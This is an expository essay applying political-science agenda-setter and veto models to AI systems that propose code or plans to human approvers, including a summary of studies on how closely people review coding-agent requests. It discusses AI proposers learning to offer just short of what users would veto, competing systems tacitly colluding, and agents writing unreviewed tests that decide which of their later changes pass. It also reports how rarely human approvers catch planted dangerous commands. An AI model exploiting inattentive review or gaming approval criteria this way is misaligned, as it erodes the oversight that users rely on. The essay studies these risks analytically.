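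Without a study, the result misses the committee's ideal by 0.2 on average under either rule. If the committee did a study under an open rule, the approver would use the findings to get exactly 0.4, which is 0.1 from the committee's ideal. That gain of 0.1 is too small to justify a study, so the committee doesn't do one. Under a closed rule, a study lets the committee get exactly 0.5, and the gain of 0.2 is enough for it to do one. The approver ends up 0.1 from her ideal under the closed rule, compared with 0.2 on average under the open one, because giving up some control gets her a better-informed bill.

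One weakness of this case is that it works only if the committee wants nearly what the approver wants. If the committee's ideal were 1, it could get a bill aimed at 0.8 accepted without a study, and would gain nothing from doing one. The closed rule would then leave the approver 0.4 from her ideal on average, twice as far as the open rule would.

The approver also doesn't have to forbid amendments completely. If amending lowers her payoff by 0.05, the committee can get 0.45 after a study, which is just enough to make the study worthwhile, and the outcome is only 0.05 from her ideal. She would be equally well off if she kept the open rule and paid a third of the cost of the study. The argument shows that an expert needs some reward for learning, but not that unrestricted control of the text is the reward that leaves the approver best off.

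The case for barring amendments is even weaker for an AI system. The developer and the user largely decide how much computation goes into a draft, so allowing edits need not reduce how thoroughly the system investigates a problem.

### What an edit costs the engineer

An engineer can usually edit a program without a formal right to do so, but the effort this takes varies, and the outcome varies with it. In the table, the fallback is 0, and the system moves the outcome as close to 1 as she will accept.

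| The engineer's alternative to accepting | Cost of that alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a few clear lines | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rework part of the program | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rework most of it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ask a second tool, whose version lands at 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| None, because she can't follow the program | | 0.8 |

The second tool helps less than its low cost suggests, because its version also misses her ideal. That version is 0.2 away from her ideal of 0.4, and using the tool costs her 0.05, so she will accept any proposal within 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 of her ideal. If the second tool also produced 1, it wouldn't help her at all.

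The last row is the original setter model, which assumes she can at least judge the result. If she can't understand the program well enough to edit it, she probably also misses some of its features, and on those the outcome can reach 1.

How a program is written affects how hard it is to change. Let *f* be the effort a user needs to read the program well enough to edit it, and *t* the effort of moving it each unit of distance toward what she wants. Correcting a miss of size *d* takes *f* + *td*, so she edits only if *d* is larger than *f*/(1 − *t*). If *f* is 0.05 and *t* is 0.5, she accepts any miss of up to 0.1. If the program is tangled and *t* is 0.8, she accepts misses of up to 0.25. A system that returns one enormous change instead of several small ones can therefore gain power over the result, even if that is only how it usually writes code.

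The calculation that gives 0.5 also assumes that the system anticipates her edits. If it always produces 1 instead, the engineer edits the program down to 0.4, which takes 0.1 in effort, so her total loss is the same as if she had accepted 0.5. If the developer trains the system to produce drafts that users keep unchanged, it may learn to stop at 0.5, just short of the point where she would bother to edit. She would then edit no drafts, but every program would still miss her ideal by 0.1. Training on the edited versions avoids this because an edit, unlike a rejection, shows where she wants the program to be.

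Some software can amend a program with almost no effort. An automatic formatter rewrites a program's spacing and line breaks to a fixed standard instead of rejecting programs that break it. For those features, *k* is zero and the generator's habits don't affect the outcome. A proof checker can't amend the substance of a program this way. If an engineer changes even one line of a program that has passed, the old proof may no longer apply. Her *k* then includes the work of producing a new proof, which she may need the same AI system to write.

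## Competing proposers

An engineer who needs the same AI system to write a new proof gains little from her right to edit, but she could give the task to a rival system instead. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal left open how much power a setter would keep when facing a rival. The usual argument that competition brings spending to the middle voter's preferred level assumes two candidates for office, who each want to win and so offer what that voter likes best. A school superintendent cares about the budget itself, and the effect of competition depends largely on this difference in motive.

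### Rivals on the same side and on opposite sides

In the running example, the approver wants 0.4 and the fallback is 0. Suppose two proposers, with ideal outcomes of 1 and 0.9, each submit one proposal, and the approver takes whichever she likes best or keeps the fallback. The proposers care only about the outcome, not about whose proposal wins. If both offer 0.8, neither has a reason to change. A higher offer would lose to the rival's 0.8, and a lower one would win but produce an outcome its proposer likes less. The approver gets 0.8, as she would with a single proposer.

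If both offer 0.4, neither can raise the outcome alone, because she would take the other's 0.4. Both offering 0.4 is therefore also an equilibrium, as is both making the same offer anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Both proposers prefer 0.8, however, and as long as the rival offers at least 0.4, offering 0.8 never leaves either of them worse off than a lower offer would. A hundred proposers with ideals between 0.9 and 1 could stay at 0.8 in the same way.

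Suppose the rival's ideal is −1. Alone, this rival would have no power, since the approver would reject everything the rival prefers to the fallback. But it can outbid the proposer at 1. If that proposer offers 0.8, which is 0.4 from the approver's ideal, the rival can offer 0.01, which is 0.39 away. The proposer at 1 answers with 0.78, the rival with 0.03, and the bidding ends only when both offer 0.4.

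| Proposers' ideals | What they care about | Outcome they would settle on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome | 0.8 |
| 1 and 0.9 | The outcome | 0.8 |
| 1 and 0.6 | The outcome | 0.6 |
| 1 and −1 | The outcome | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0.9 | The outcome and being chosen | 0.4 |

The last row adds a reward for being chosen, such as a fee, and settles ties by coin toss. When both proposers offer 0.8, each wins half the time. A proposer that offers 0.79 instead always wins and gives up only 0.01, so it will do this if half the reward is worth more to it than 0.01. The rival then offers 0.78, and so on down to 0.4. Proposers' motives and the spread of their ideals therefore matter more than the number of proposers.

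A second superintendent proposing school budgets would help taxpayers much less than a group that wants to spend almost nothing. Romer and Rosenthal expected groups that want low or moderate spending to gain a lot from weakening the setter, but they warned that organising such groups might be very costly, especially if outsiders find it hard to get a proposal onto the ballot.

### Bidding for a responder

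The ultimatum game changes in a similar way if several proposers face one responder. Suppose each proposer offers her a division of $10, she can accept only one offer, and the proposers she turns down get nothing. If the best offer gives her $5, a losing proposer can offer $5.01 and keep $4.99 instead of nothing. In theory the offers rise until she gets almost the whole sum. Even a proposer who wants an even split can't get one, because someone else will offer her more.

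A responder facing a single proposer protects herself mainly by being willing to refuse a small share, but when several proposers compete she can wait for the best offer. Bidding on the line stops at 0.4 because the approver has what she wants, whereas a responder who always wants more money never reaches such a point.

Competition this fierce can discourage proposers from entering. If preparing an offer costs $1 and every proposer expects to earn almost nothing, only one may prepare an offer, and the responder again faces a monopolist. This matters less for AI systems when the user pays for the computation whether or not she accepts the result.

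### A person with several misaligned AI systems

An AI system usually supplies both a finished option and the information a person uses to judge her options. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts and who can question several AI systems that know more. The developers first fix how their systems will respond, as they do when they train and release a model. The person knows how the systems behave and uses them as well as she can. Each developer, or the system itself, cares about which action she takes.

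The main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs, with no negative weights, plus a constant, comes within a small error ε of her payoff for every action and every state of the world. No single system's payoff has to match hers. Apart from the constant, her payoff must lie in or near the convex hull of the systems' payoffs, which is the set of all such averages.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to the patient and drug B is worth 5. Each company's system counts the patient's benefit and adds 3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Company A's system scores drug A at 9 and drug B at 5, and company B's system scores them at 6 and 8. The averages are 7.5 and 6.5, each 1.5 above the patient's benefit. Company B's system would recommend the wrong drug on its own, but the companies'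 biases cancel in the average. An interest that both companies shared, such as selling more drugs of every kind, wouldn't cancel.

The simplest guarantee applies when the person tries out all the systems and then uses only the best one. In every equilibrium, her payoff is at least what she would get with a perfectly aligned system, minus 2ε. The guarantee requires that the payoffs of the systems she rejects still depend on what she does.

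The contest between systems with ideals of 1 and −1 is a one-dimensional version of this result. Suppose everyone's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. Then 0.7 times the loss of the system at 1 plus 0.3 times the loss of the system at −1 equals the loss of a person at 0.4, plus a constant of 0.84. Any offer that lowers her loss must therefore lower at least one system's loss, and that system will make the offer. For example, if the outcome were 0.5, either system could offer 0.4 instead, and she would choose it. This would raise the loss of the system at 1 by 0.11 and lower the loss of the system at −1 by 0.29. The weighted sum would fall by 0.01, the same amount as her loss. With ideals of 1 and 0.9, every weighted average has an ideal between 0.9 and 1, so the condition fails for a person at 0.4.

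The condition is enough to protect her, but it isn't always necessary. If the proposers' losses depend on plain distance, no average of the losses at 1 and −1 matches hers, yet the bidding still ends at 0.4. Now suppose there are two features and she wants 0.4 on both, while one system wants 1 and 0.4 and the other wants 0.4 and 1. No average of their ideals equals hers, but each system can outbid the other by giving up a little of the feature it favours, until she gets 0.4 on both. In this setting, two systems that lean in different directions are enough, provided that she can see both features and the systems can adjust their offers finely.

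### What she has to know, and what the systems have to know

When a person consults all the systems at once, the condition on payoffs is not enough, so Collina and colleagues also assume that a perfectly aligned system could lead her to her best action. It could do this by telling her everything it knows, if she can take in that much.

They relax this assumption for a person who honestly reports what she expects from each action and chooses better-looking actions more often than worse ones, instead of always choosing the best-looking one. Small differences in what she learns then cause only small differences in what she does. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the systems' information overlap enough that learning one makes the other less valuable.

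With two actions and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula behind this result requires about 600 trillion rounds to bring the allowance for error in her estimates down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Actual conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The developers must also take account of one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney. Defendants are guilty two thirds of the time. The judge gets a payoff of 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the attorney only from acquittals, and each gains more if that verdict is correct. Their payoffs add up to the judge's.

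Suppose the prosecutor and the attorney each plan as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The attorney reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half the guilty ones. Defendants reported as innocent are then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits in a tie. So a third of all defendants are guilty but go free, and the judge averages 5/3 instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew the attorney's plan could double the number of guilty people convicted by revealing the truth, and could get even more convictions by also reporting nearly all the innocent defendants as guilty. The attorney would then gain by revealing more. By the theorem, at least one of them would gain by changing its plan whenever the judge gets less than the full 2. Consulting several biased sources doesn't give the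 judge the truth unless the sources respond to one another.

### Evidence on the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether averages of AI judgements come closer to a person's judgements than any single system's do. In one test, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the person and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model, given 100 reworded prompts, stood in for the AI systems. The best weighted average had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single system. In another test, the model's versions rated films, and the target was the average rating from real viewers. Here the reduction was about 71 percent.

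Equal weights did badly, and for films they did worse than the best single system. The theorem's guarantee requires only that the right weights exist, so the person doesn't need to find them.

They also compared nine language models' answers with Americans' answers to an opinion survey on subjects such as race, gender and climate. For randomly chosen respondents, the best non-negative combination of the models' answers was consistently closer to the respondent's answers than any single model's were.

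These tests measure average error, but the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states. A combination that is close on most questions can still be far off on an important one. The ethics test also makes a close match easier to get, because one model played both the person and the systems.

In a separate set of simulations, Collina and colleagues checked the outcome of the competition with three to nine possible actions and up to six AI systems. In the worst equilibrium for the person, she always did at least as well as the theorem predicted, and usually better. Adding a second system significantly improved her result in most cases. Unlike real developers, however, the simulated developers could calculate their best responses exactly.

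The condition can also hold if every developer aims at the person's interests and misses at random. The errors then average out, but slowly. With 10 actions and 10 states, the proof requires 415 independently developed systems to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. At that ε, the person could still lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few markets have so many developers, and the calculation fails if their errors aren't independent.

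Collina and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. The model assumes that the person draws the right conclusions from what she hears and that systems don't change while she uses them. Systems that remember past users and adapt to them may behave differently. The model also covers only a single person, or many people who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) considers many users with different aims. One of its conditions reverses the original, requiring each provider's payoff to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' payoffs.

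### More agents instead of a stricter standard

An approver who faces one agent can secure half of what she would get by searching herself, but only if she knows enough to set a good threshold. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies whether competition between agents could make that knowledge unnecessary. In the paper's model, each agent has its own set of solutions and submits some of them, and the approver picks one. Only the agent whose solution she picks gains.

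The AI system in the earlier example prefers its patch, worth 2 to the engineer, to its repair, worth 6, or its rewrite, worth 10. Suppose a second system's best solution is worth 5 to her. If the first system submits the patch, the second can win. The first system therefore submits the repair, and the engineer gets 6 without announcing any threshold. The first system would have to submit the rewrite if its rival's best solution were worth 8, but could win with the patch if that solution were worth 1.

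Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when the agents know one another's solutions, the approver gets a solution at least as good as the second-best agent's best one, even if she doesn't know how likely good solutions are. The table applies this result to systems that each write ten drafts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rival systems | Average quality of the best draft | Guaranteed average quality, with no threshold |
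|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The figure for one system assumes that it submits the draft she likes least. Adding a second system raises the guarantee far more than adding any later one. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also account for the burden of examining submissions. If examining each one is as bad for her as losing 0.01 in quality, she does best with five systems, because a sixth adds less than 0.01 to the guarantee.

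These figures depend on the agents being equally capable. If one agent is far better than the rest, the second-best agent's solutions put almost no pressure on it, and no rule that ignores the odds can protect the approver. A threshold set from the odds then guarantees her only half of the benchmark, the same as with one agent. If the agents are similarly skilled, the guarantee is much better and often approaches the best available solution as the number of agents or solutions grows.

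The outcome also depends on the agents' information about one another. Suppose two systems can each submit a rewrite worth 10 to the engineer and 1 to the system, or a patch worth about 2 to her and 9 to the system. Neither can tell whose patch she will like better. If both submit patches, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of 4.5. A system that switched to the rewrite would win for certain but get only 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit patches. If the systems could tell which patch was worse, the one with the worse patch would submit the rewrite instead, because its patch would lose.

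More competitors help in this case. With ten systems, each system's patch wins a tenth of the time and gives it an average of 0.9, less than the 1 it would get from a sure win with the rewrite. With nine or fewer, the systems can keep proposing patches.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that, without assuming that agents are similar and that their preferences are independent of the approver's, agents who don't know one another's solutions may all propose the ones worst for her. When both assumptions hold and values are spread evenly, the paper gives a plan that gets her the best solution. But the plan is only an approximate equilibrium. Even with many agents, one of them might gain up to about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 by departing from it, so it is doubtful that self-interested agents would follow it.

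### Ten copies of one model

An engineer who submits a task to one model ten times gets ten drafts to search through, but they all come from one proposer and don't compete. The model gains nothing when she prefers one draft to another, and no draft improves because of the others.

Suppose a system's drafts are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.3 on the line, and she keeps the one nearest her ideal, 0.4. The draft she keeps is at 1 on average if she sees one draft, about 0.75 if she sees ten, and about 0.71 if she sees a hundred. It can never be below 0.7. A single draft from a second system, whose drafts are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, would be 0.17 from her ideal on average, compared with 0.31 for the best of a hundred drafts from the first.

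Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market in which ten AI agents built from one model forecast the answers to 50 questions. For four families of models, the correlation between the errors of two agents from the same model averaged 0.68. If *n* forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging

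*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten agents this is about 1.4, and even a million agents would be worth only about 1.5. The market of ten answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, and one agent alone answered 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

### Models that learned from the same material

Using different developers' models doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper suggests that the causes are overlapping training data from the public internet, similar fine-tuning on people's ratings of answers, and similar designs.

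These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Two excellent forecasters might both give an event a 60 percent chance, and if it doesn't happen, they make the same error without having copied each other. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect, which depends in part on how difficult the questions are. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, one would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68 percent of questions. But suppose 70 percent of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has a one in three chance on the rest. Each model is still right 80 percent of the time, but they are now both right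 or both wrong on 87 percent of questions, even though neither influences the other.

The objection matters more to someone asking whether developers should train their models differently than to an engineer deciding whether to buy a second system. If both systems fail on the same hard tasks, for whatever reason, the second helps her on those tasks only when their wrong answers differ, because the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so she gets no such signal.

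Similar tastes undermine competition just as similar errors do. If every available system prefers elaborate programs and the systems differ in nothing else, their offers can stay at 0.8, as with the ideals of 1 and 0.9. Competition has no effect on a feature the engineer doesn't compare, since no system can win by moving closer to the engineer's preference on it.

Each buyer may have good reasons to choose the same system as everyone else. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet cause failures that leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects is turned down everywhere. Variety need not mean lower quality, because many tasks have many equally accurate models that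 give different answers in individual cases.

### Proposers that stop undercutting

Even proposers that want to be chosen may learn not to outbid one another. Suppose two proposers divide $10 with a responder every day, and each offers her $1. She chooses them equally often, so each averages $4.50 a day. One of them could offer $1.01 and make $8.99 that day. But if the other then offers her the full $10 every day, neither earns anything afterwards. If they value each day's earnings at least half as much as the previous day's, a proposer earns less overall by outbidding the other than by continuing to offer $1.

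They can do this without messages or an explicit agreement, as long as they can see and remember what won. With ten proposers, each averages 90 cents a day, and the arrangement lasts only if they value each day at least 90 percent as much as the one before. Adding proposers therefore makes tacit agreement harder to sustain.

A system that keeps no record of earlier tasks can't punish a rival for undercutting. A developer that trains its system on the results of many comparisons could unintentionally produce the same pattern, since the training would favour whatever earned the most over time. An approver can make this harder by not telling the systems which submissions won, but they then also learn less about what she wants.

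Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that copies of one model, or AI systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Competition has a limited effect in his model even when the AIs bargain separately. Several AIs that don't care about people's welfare compete to work with them, and each will give people at most the share of output that human help adds. If an AI could produce 80 percent as much alone, people would get at most 20 percent, however many AIs were bidding. If the AI needed no help, people would get nothing.

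The reward for being chosen, which brought the outcome down to 0.4 in the simple case, depends on how a developer makes its money. A developer that relies on an engineer's fees will concede a lot to win her business. One that makes its money elsewhere, and only wants to influence how her program turns out, may care little whether she chooses it and behave like the proposers who stayed at 0.8.

### Whoever chooses the finalists

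An approver can rarely examine every possible proposal. A legislature, for example, has limited time for debate, so somebody decides which bills get a vote. In *Auctioning off the Agenda*, Čopič and Katz (2012) model committees that write proposals for a scheduler, who selects some of them for the whole body to accept or reject. The committees compete to have their proposals selected, which moves the outcome towards what the scheduler wants.

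In their example, a defence committee wants to invade a hostile country and a health committee wants to pay for poor people's health care. Only one proposal can go forward. Each committee prefers the status quo to the other's plan. The scheduler likes the status quo best, then the invasion, then the health plan. If both committees propose their plans, the scheduler picks the invasion. The health committee therefore does better by proposing no change, which the scheduler then picks. If only one committee, chosen at random, could propose, its plan would go forward.

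The same happens on the line. Suppose proposers at 1 and −1 submit proposals to a scheduler, who passes one to the approver at 0.4.

| Scheduler's ideal | Proposal the approver receives |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

The proposers compete as hard as before, but for the scheduler's choice. The approver's veto limits the outcome only at 0 and 0.8, as it would with a single proposer. Čopič and Katz also draw a hopeful conclusion, because a moderate scheduler can get moderate results from extreme committees. But when the proposals divide money, the scheduler may be able to keep a large part of it, and can keep more if a proposal needs fewer votes to pass.

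A program that sends an engineer's request to several AI systems and shows her one result is a scheduler in this sense. If it ranks drafts by how many tests they pass, the systems compete on passing tests. If one of the competing developers makes the program, that developer's preferences may decide which drafts she sees. Picking a draft at random would remove the bias but also the competition, because no proposer could improve its chances by moving towards her ideal. The proposer at 1 would submit 0.8 and the proposer at −1 would submit 0, and either is 0.4 from her ideal. She benefits from competition only if she compares the drafts herself or the program ranks them as she would.

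## How people approve AI proposals in practice

An engineer benefits from comparing an AI system's drafts, or from her right to refuse one, only if she reads them. Companies that make or use coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a user's computer, have begun to publish figures on how closely users review the agents' proposals.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval.

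A plan affects what the user ends up with, while a command is usually a routine step towards something she has already asked for. She may also reject a plan just to get a revised one, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean she thought the plan was bad.

The 97 percent figure leaves out approvals that users gave in advance. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

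The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

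*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work, while a consultant can ask for changes but may be unable to make them herself. A user who stops answering requests and starts watching would move up one level, from approver to observer. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the level separately from how capable the system is, since even a very capable agent can be made to consult its user before every action.

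Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

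Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and missed only 6 of those that the testers refused. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work, and the real rate may be higher. Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, and it published the results to support making the check the default.

Its data from real use suggest the same thing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. However, a language model graded the sessions, and users of the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

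The automatic check is a verifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It does not assess whether a sorting routine is more elaborate than the user wants. Replacing a tired approver with a check like this could prevent a lot of damage while leaving the generator's power over everything else unchanged.

### Code that gets merged

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied finished code at a software company, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, and it is merged when the company accepts it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. By the end of the study, the company attributed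 about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in April 2026, when each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so most of the reviews that disappeared were reviews with comments.

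The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals miss undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals also can't measure proposer power, because a program at 0.8 that works will stay in place even if the engineer would have written one at 0.4.

Reviewers don't seem to approve AI's work more readily than a colleague's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI's work merged about as often as the others. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer between first review and merging. Review fell mainly because of the volume of pull requests. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits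 on AI tool spending, so other companies may see a different pattern.

Open-source projects vary more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI research projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI.

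*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merges almost nothing without review. In projects that do skip review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, along with 41 percent of their refactorings (rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged) and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the range was 8 to 14 percent. The paper suggests that projects skip review for the changes that look least risky. It is doubtful that tests are low-risk, because they determine which later changes pass, so an agent whose tests nobody reads helps set the criteria for approving its own work.

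### Why a high approval rate settles little

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The approval rate of a user who catches every dangerous request will be only 0.1 percentage points lower than that of a user who catches none, so either user could have an approval rate of 97 percent.

A high approval rate is compatible with very different amounts of proposer power. The approver may pass nearly everything because the proposals are what she wants, because she isn't looking, or because the proposer foresees what she would refuse and stops just short of it. The same is true of presidential vetoes. If Congress knew exactly which bills a president would sign, there would be no vetoes, yet the threat of one would have shaped every bill.

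In the running case, all three explanations produce an approval rate of 100 percent.

| Why she approves | Outcome with a fallback of 0 | Outcome with a fallback of 0.3 | Response to a planted proposal at 1 | Distance from a version she wrote first (fallback 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system tends to produce 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Rejects | 0 |
| The system wants 1 and foresees her veto | 0.8 | 0.5 | Rejects | 0.4 |
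| The system wants 1 and she doesn't look | 1 | 1 | Approves | 0.6 |

Planting a bad proposal shows whether the approver is paying attention. As with the school boards, changing her fallback, meaning what she gets if she rejects, shows whether she approves proposals because they are good or because the system offers just enough to avoid a veto. If the system doesn't know that her fallback has improved, it will keep offering 0.8 and she will start to refuse, which also shows that it was anticipating her vetoes. Asking her to write her own version before she sees the system's shows how far the outcome has moved from what she wanted, although writing it may change what she wants.

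Anthropic's experiment, which gave testers a planted proposal, strongly suggests that people review single commands inattentively. But people reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they read at least some of them and that the system doesn't foresee all their objections. The figures from He and colleagues could reflect either inattention or good proposals, because nobody knows what the silent reviewers would have written themselves.

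An AI system can anticipate vetoes only if it has some information about them, such as a record of what this user refused before or training on which outputs users accepted. Comparing the system's drafts from before and after that training would help show whether it had learned to anticipate vetoes. If it had, features that users check would settle near the limit of what they accept, while features they ignore would drift towards whatever else the training rewarded.

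### Language models that face a veto

Fuad Ali (2026; not the Ali of the leapfrogging study), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested whether a language model refrains from vetoing when it has good reason to refrain. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups, and each copy was told to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy made the only offer, and a single no vote left all three groups with the fallback. Before the offer, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan publicly asked for a different one.

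These were the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer | Representative who made the request | Third representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other plan that helps everyone | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter would offer the plan that gives the three groups 57, 47 and 50, because it is the setter's favourite among the plans that all three prefer to the fallback. The AI model instead offered a plan that gives them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so the fallback took effect and the proposer's group got 41.

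In 60 games, the proposer offered a plan that helped everyone only 6 times, and only 2 of those offers were the setter's plan. When it was shown a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, it made 31 such offers, and 14 were the setter's plan. Both versions had the full table of payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, so the failure seems to come from how the model used the information. However, Ali notes that a proposer shown the counts could also do well just by picking any plan marked with a three.

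The voters made no such mistakes. They passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. A record of the votes alone would make that representative look like the obstacle, even though in every game she had asked for a plan that helped all three groups.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed when two votes were enough, and all 15 made someone lose points. When all three had to agree, only 2 passed, and both helped everyone. The stricter rule protected the groups from losses but didn't produce good proposals.

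These results suggest that not every capable generator will find the limit of what people will accept. But the proposer made one offer per game and had no training on past vetoes, and the same model played all three parts. A developer that trains on users' approvals gives its model the feedback this proposer lacked.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models also played the ultimatum game and rejected low offers, much as people do, unless instructed to act as pure maximisers. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), simulated people offered an average of 41 out of 100, within the usual human range, and often rejected low offers. Their profiles came from a survey of real people, so their generosity is better evidence of how well a model can imitate people than of how a coding agent would treat its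 user. No person voted on the offers in Ali's games or in these simulations, so neither measures how far an AI proposer can move a human approver.

### Picking from an AI's ideas or starting with one's own

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after writing three ideas of their own.

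People who started with the AI came up with fewer ideas than the others, and their ideas were closer to the AI's in wording. Qin and colleagues measured this similarity by shared terms, which would miss borrowed ideas that people had reworded.

The design itself explains part of the difference in wording, since the second group had to write three ideas before seeing any of the AI's. That group also spent about a quarter more time on the task. The experiment shows that the order affects what people hand in, but it doesn't show which list they would have preferred.

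*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) had 47 people write both with and without an AI suggestion. Their texts moved modestly towards the AI's in word choice, structure and the feelings they expressed about particular aspects of the subject, but the change in overall meaning could have been chance. Most of the effect came from a task in which the AI gave a finished answer. Their writing moved less when it gave only a scaffold to build on.

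People also seem to accept suggestions that are far from their own ideal. Writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) took suggestions that broadly agreed with them, and one said the suggestions "didn't contradict what I was going to say." Many were more willing to accept a suggestion because they saw it as a template they could change later, although in theory being able to edit easily makes an approver stricter. Accepting on that basis does considerable harm unless they make the changes. Some writers were more cautious, and one avoided the suggestions after noticing how positive they all were.

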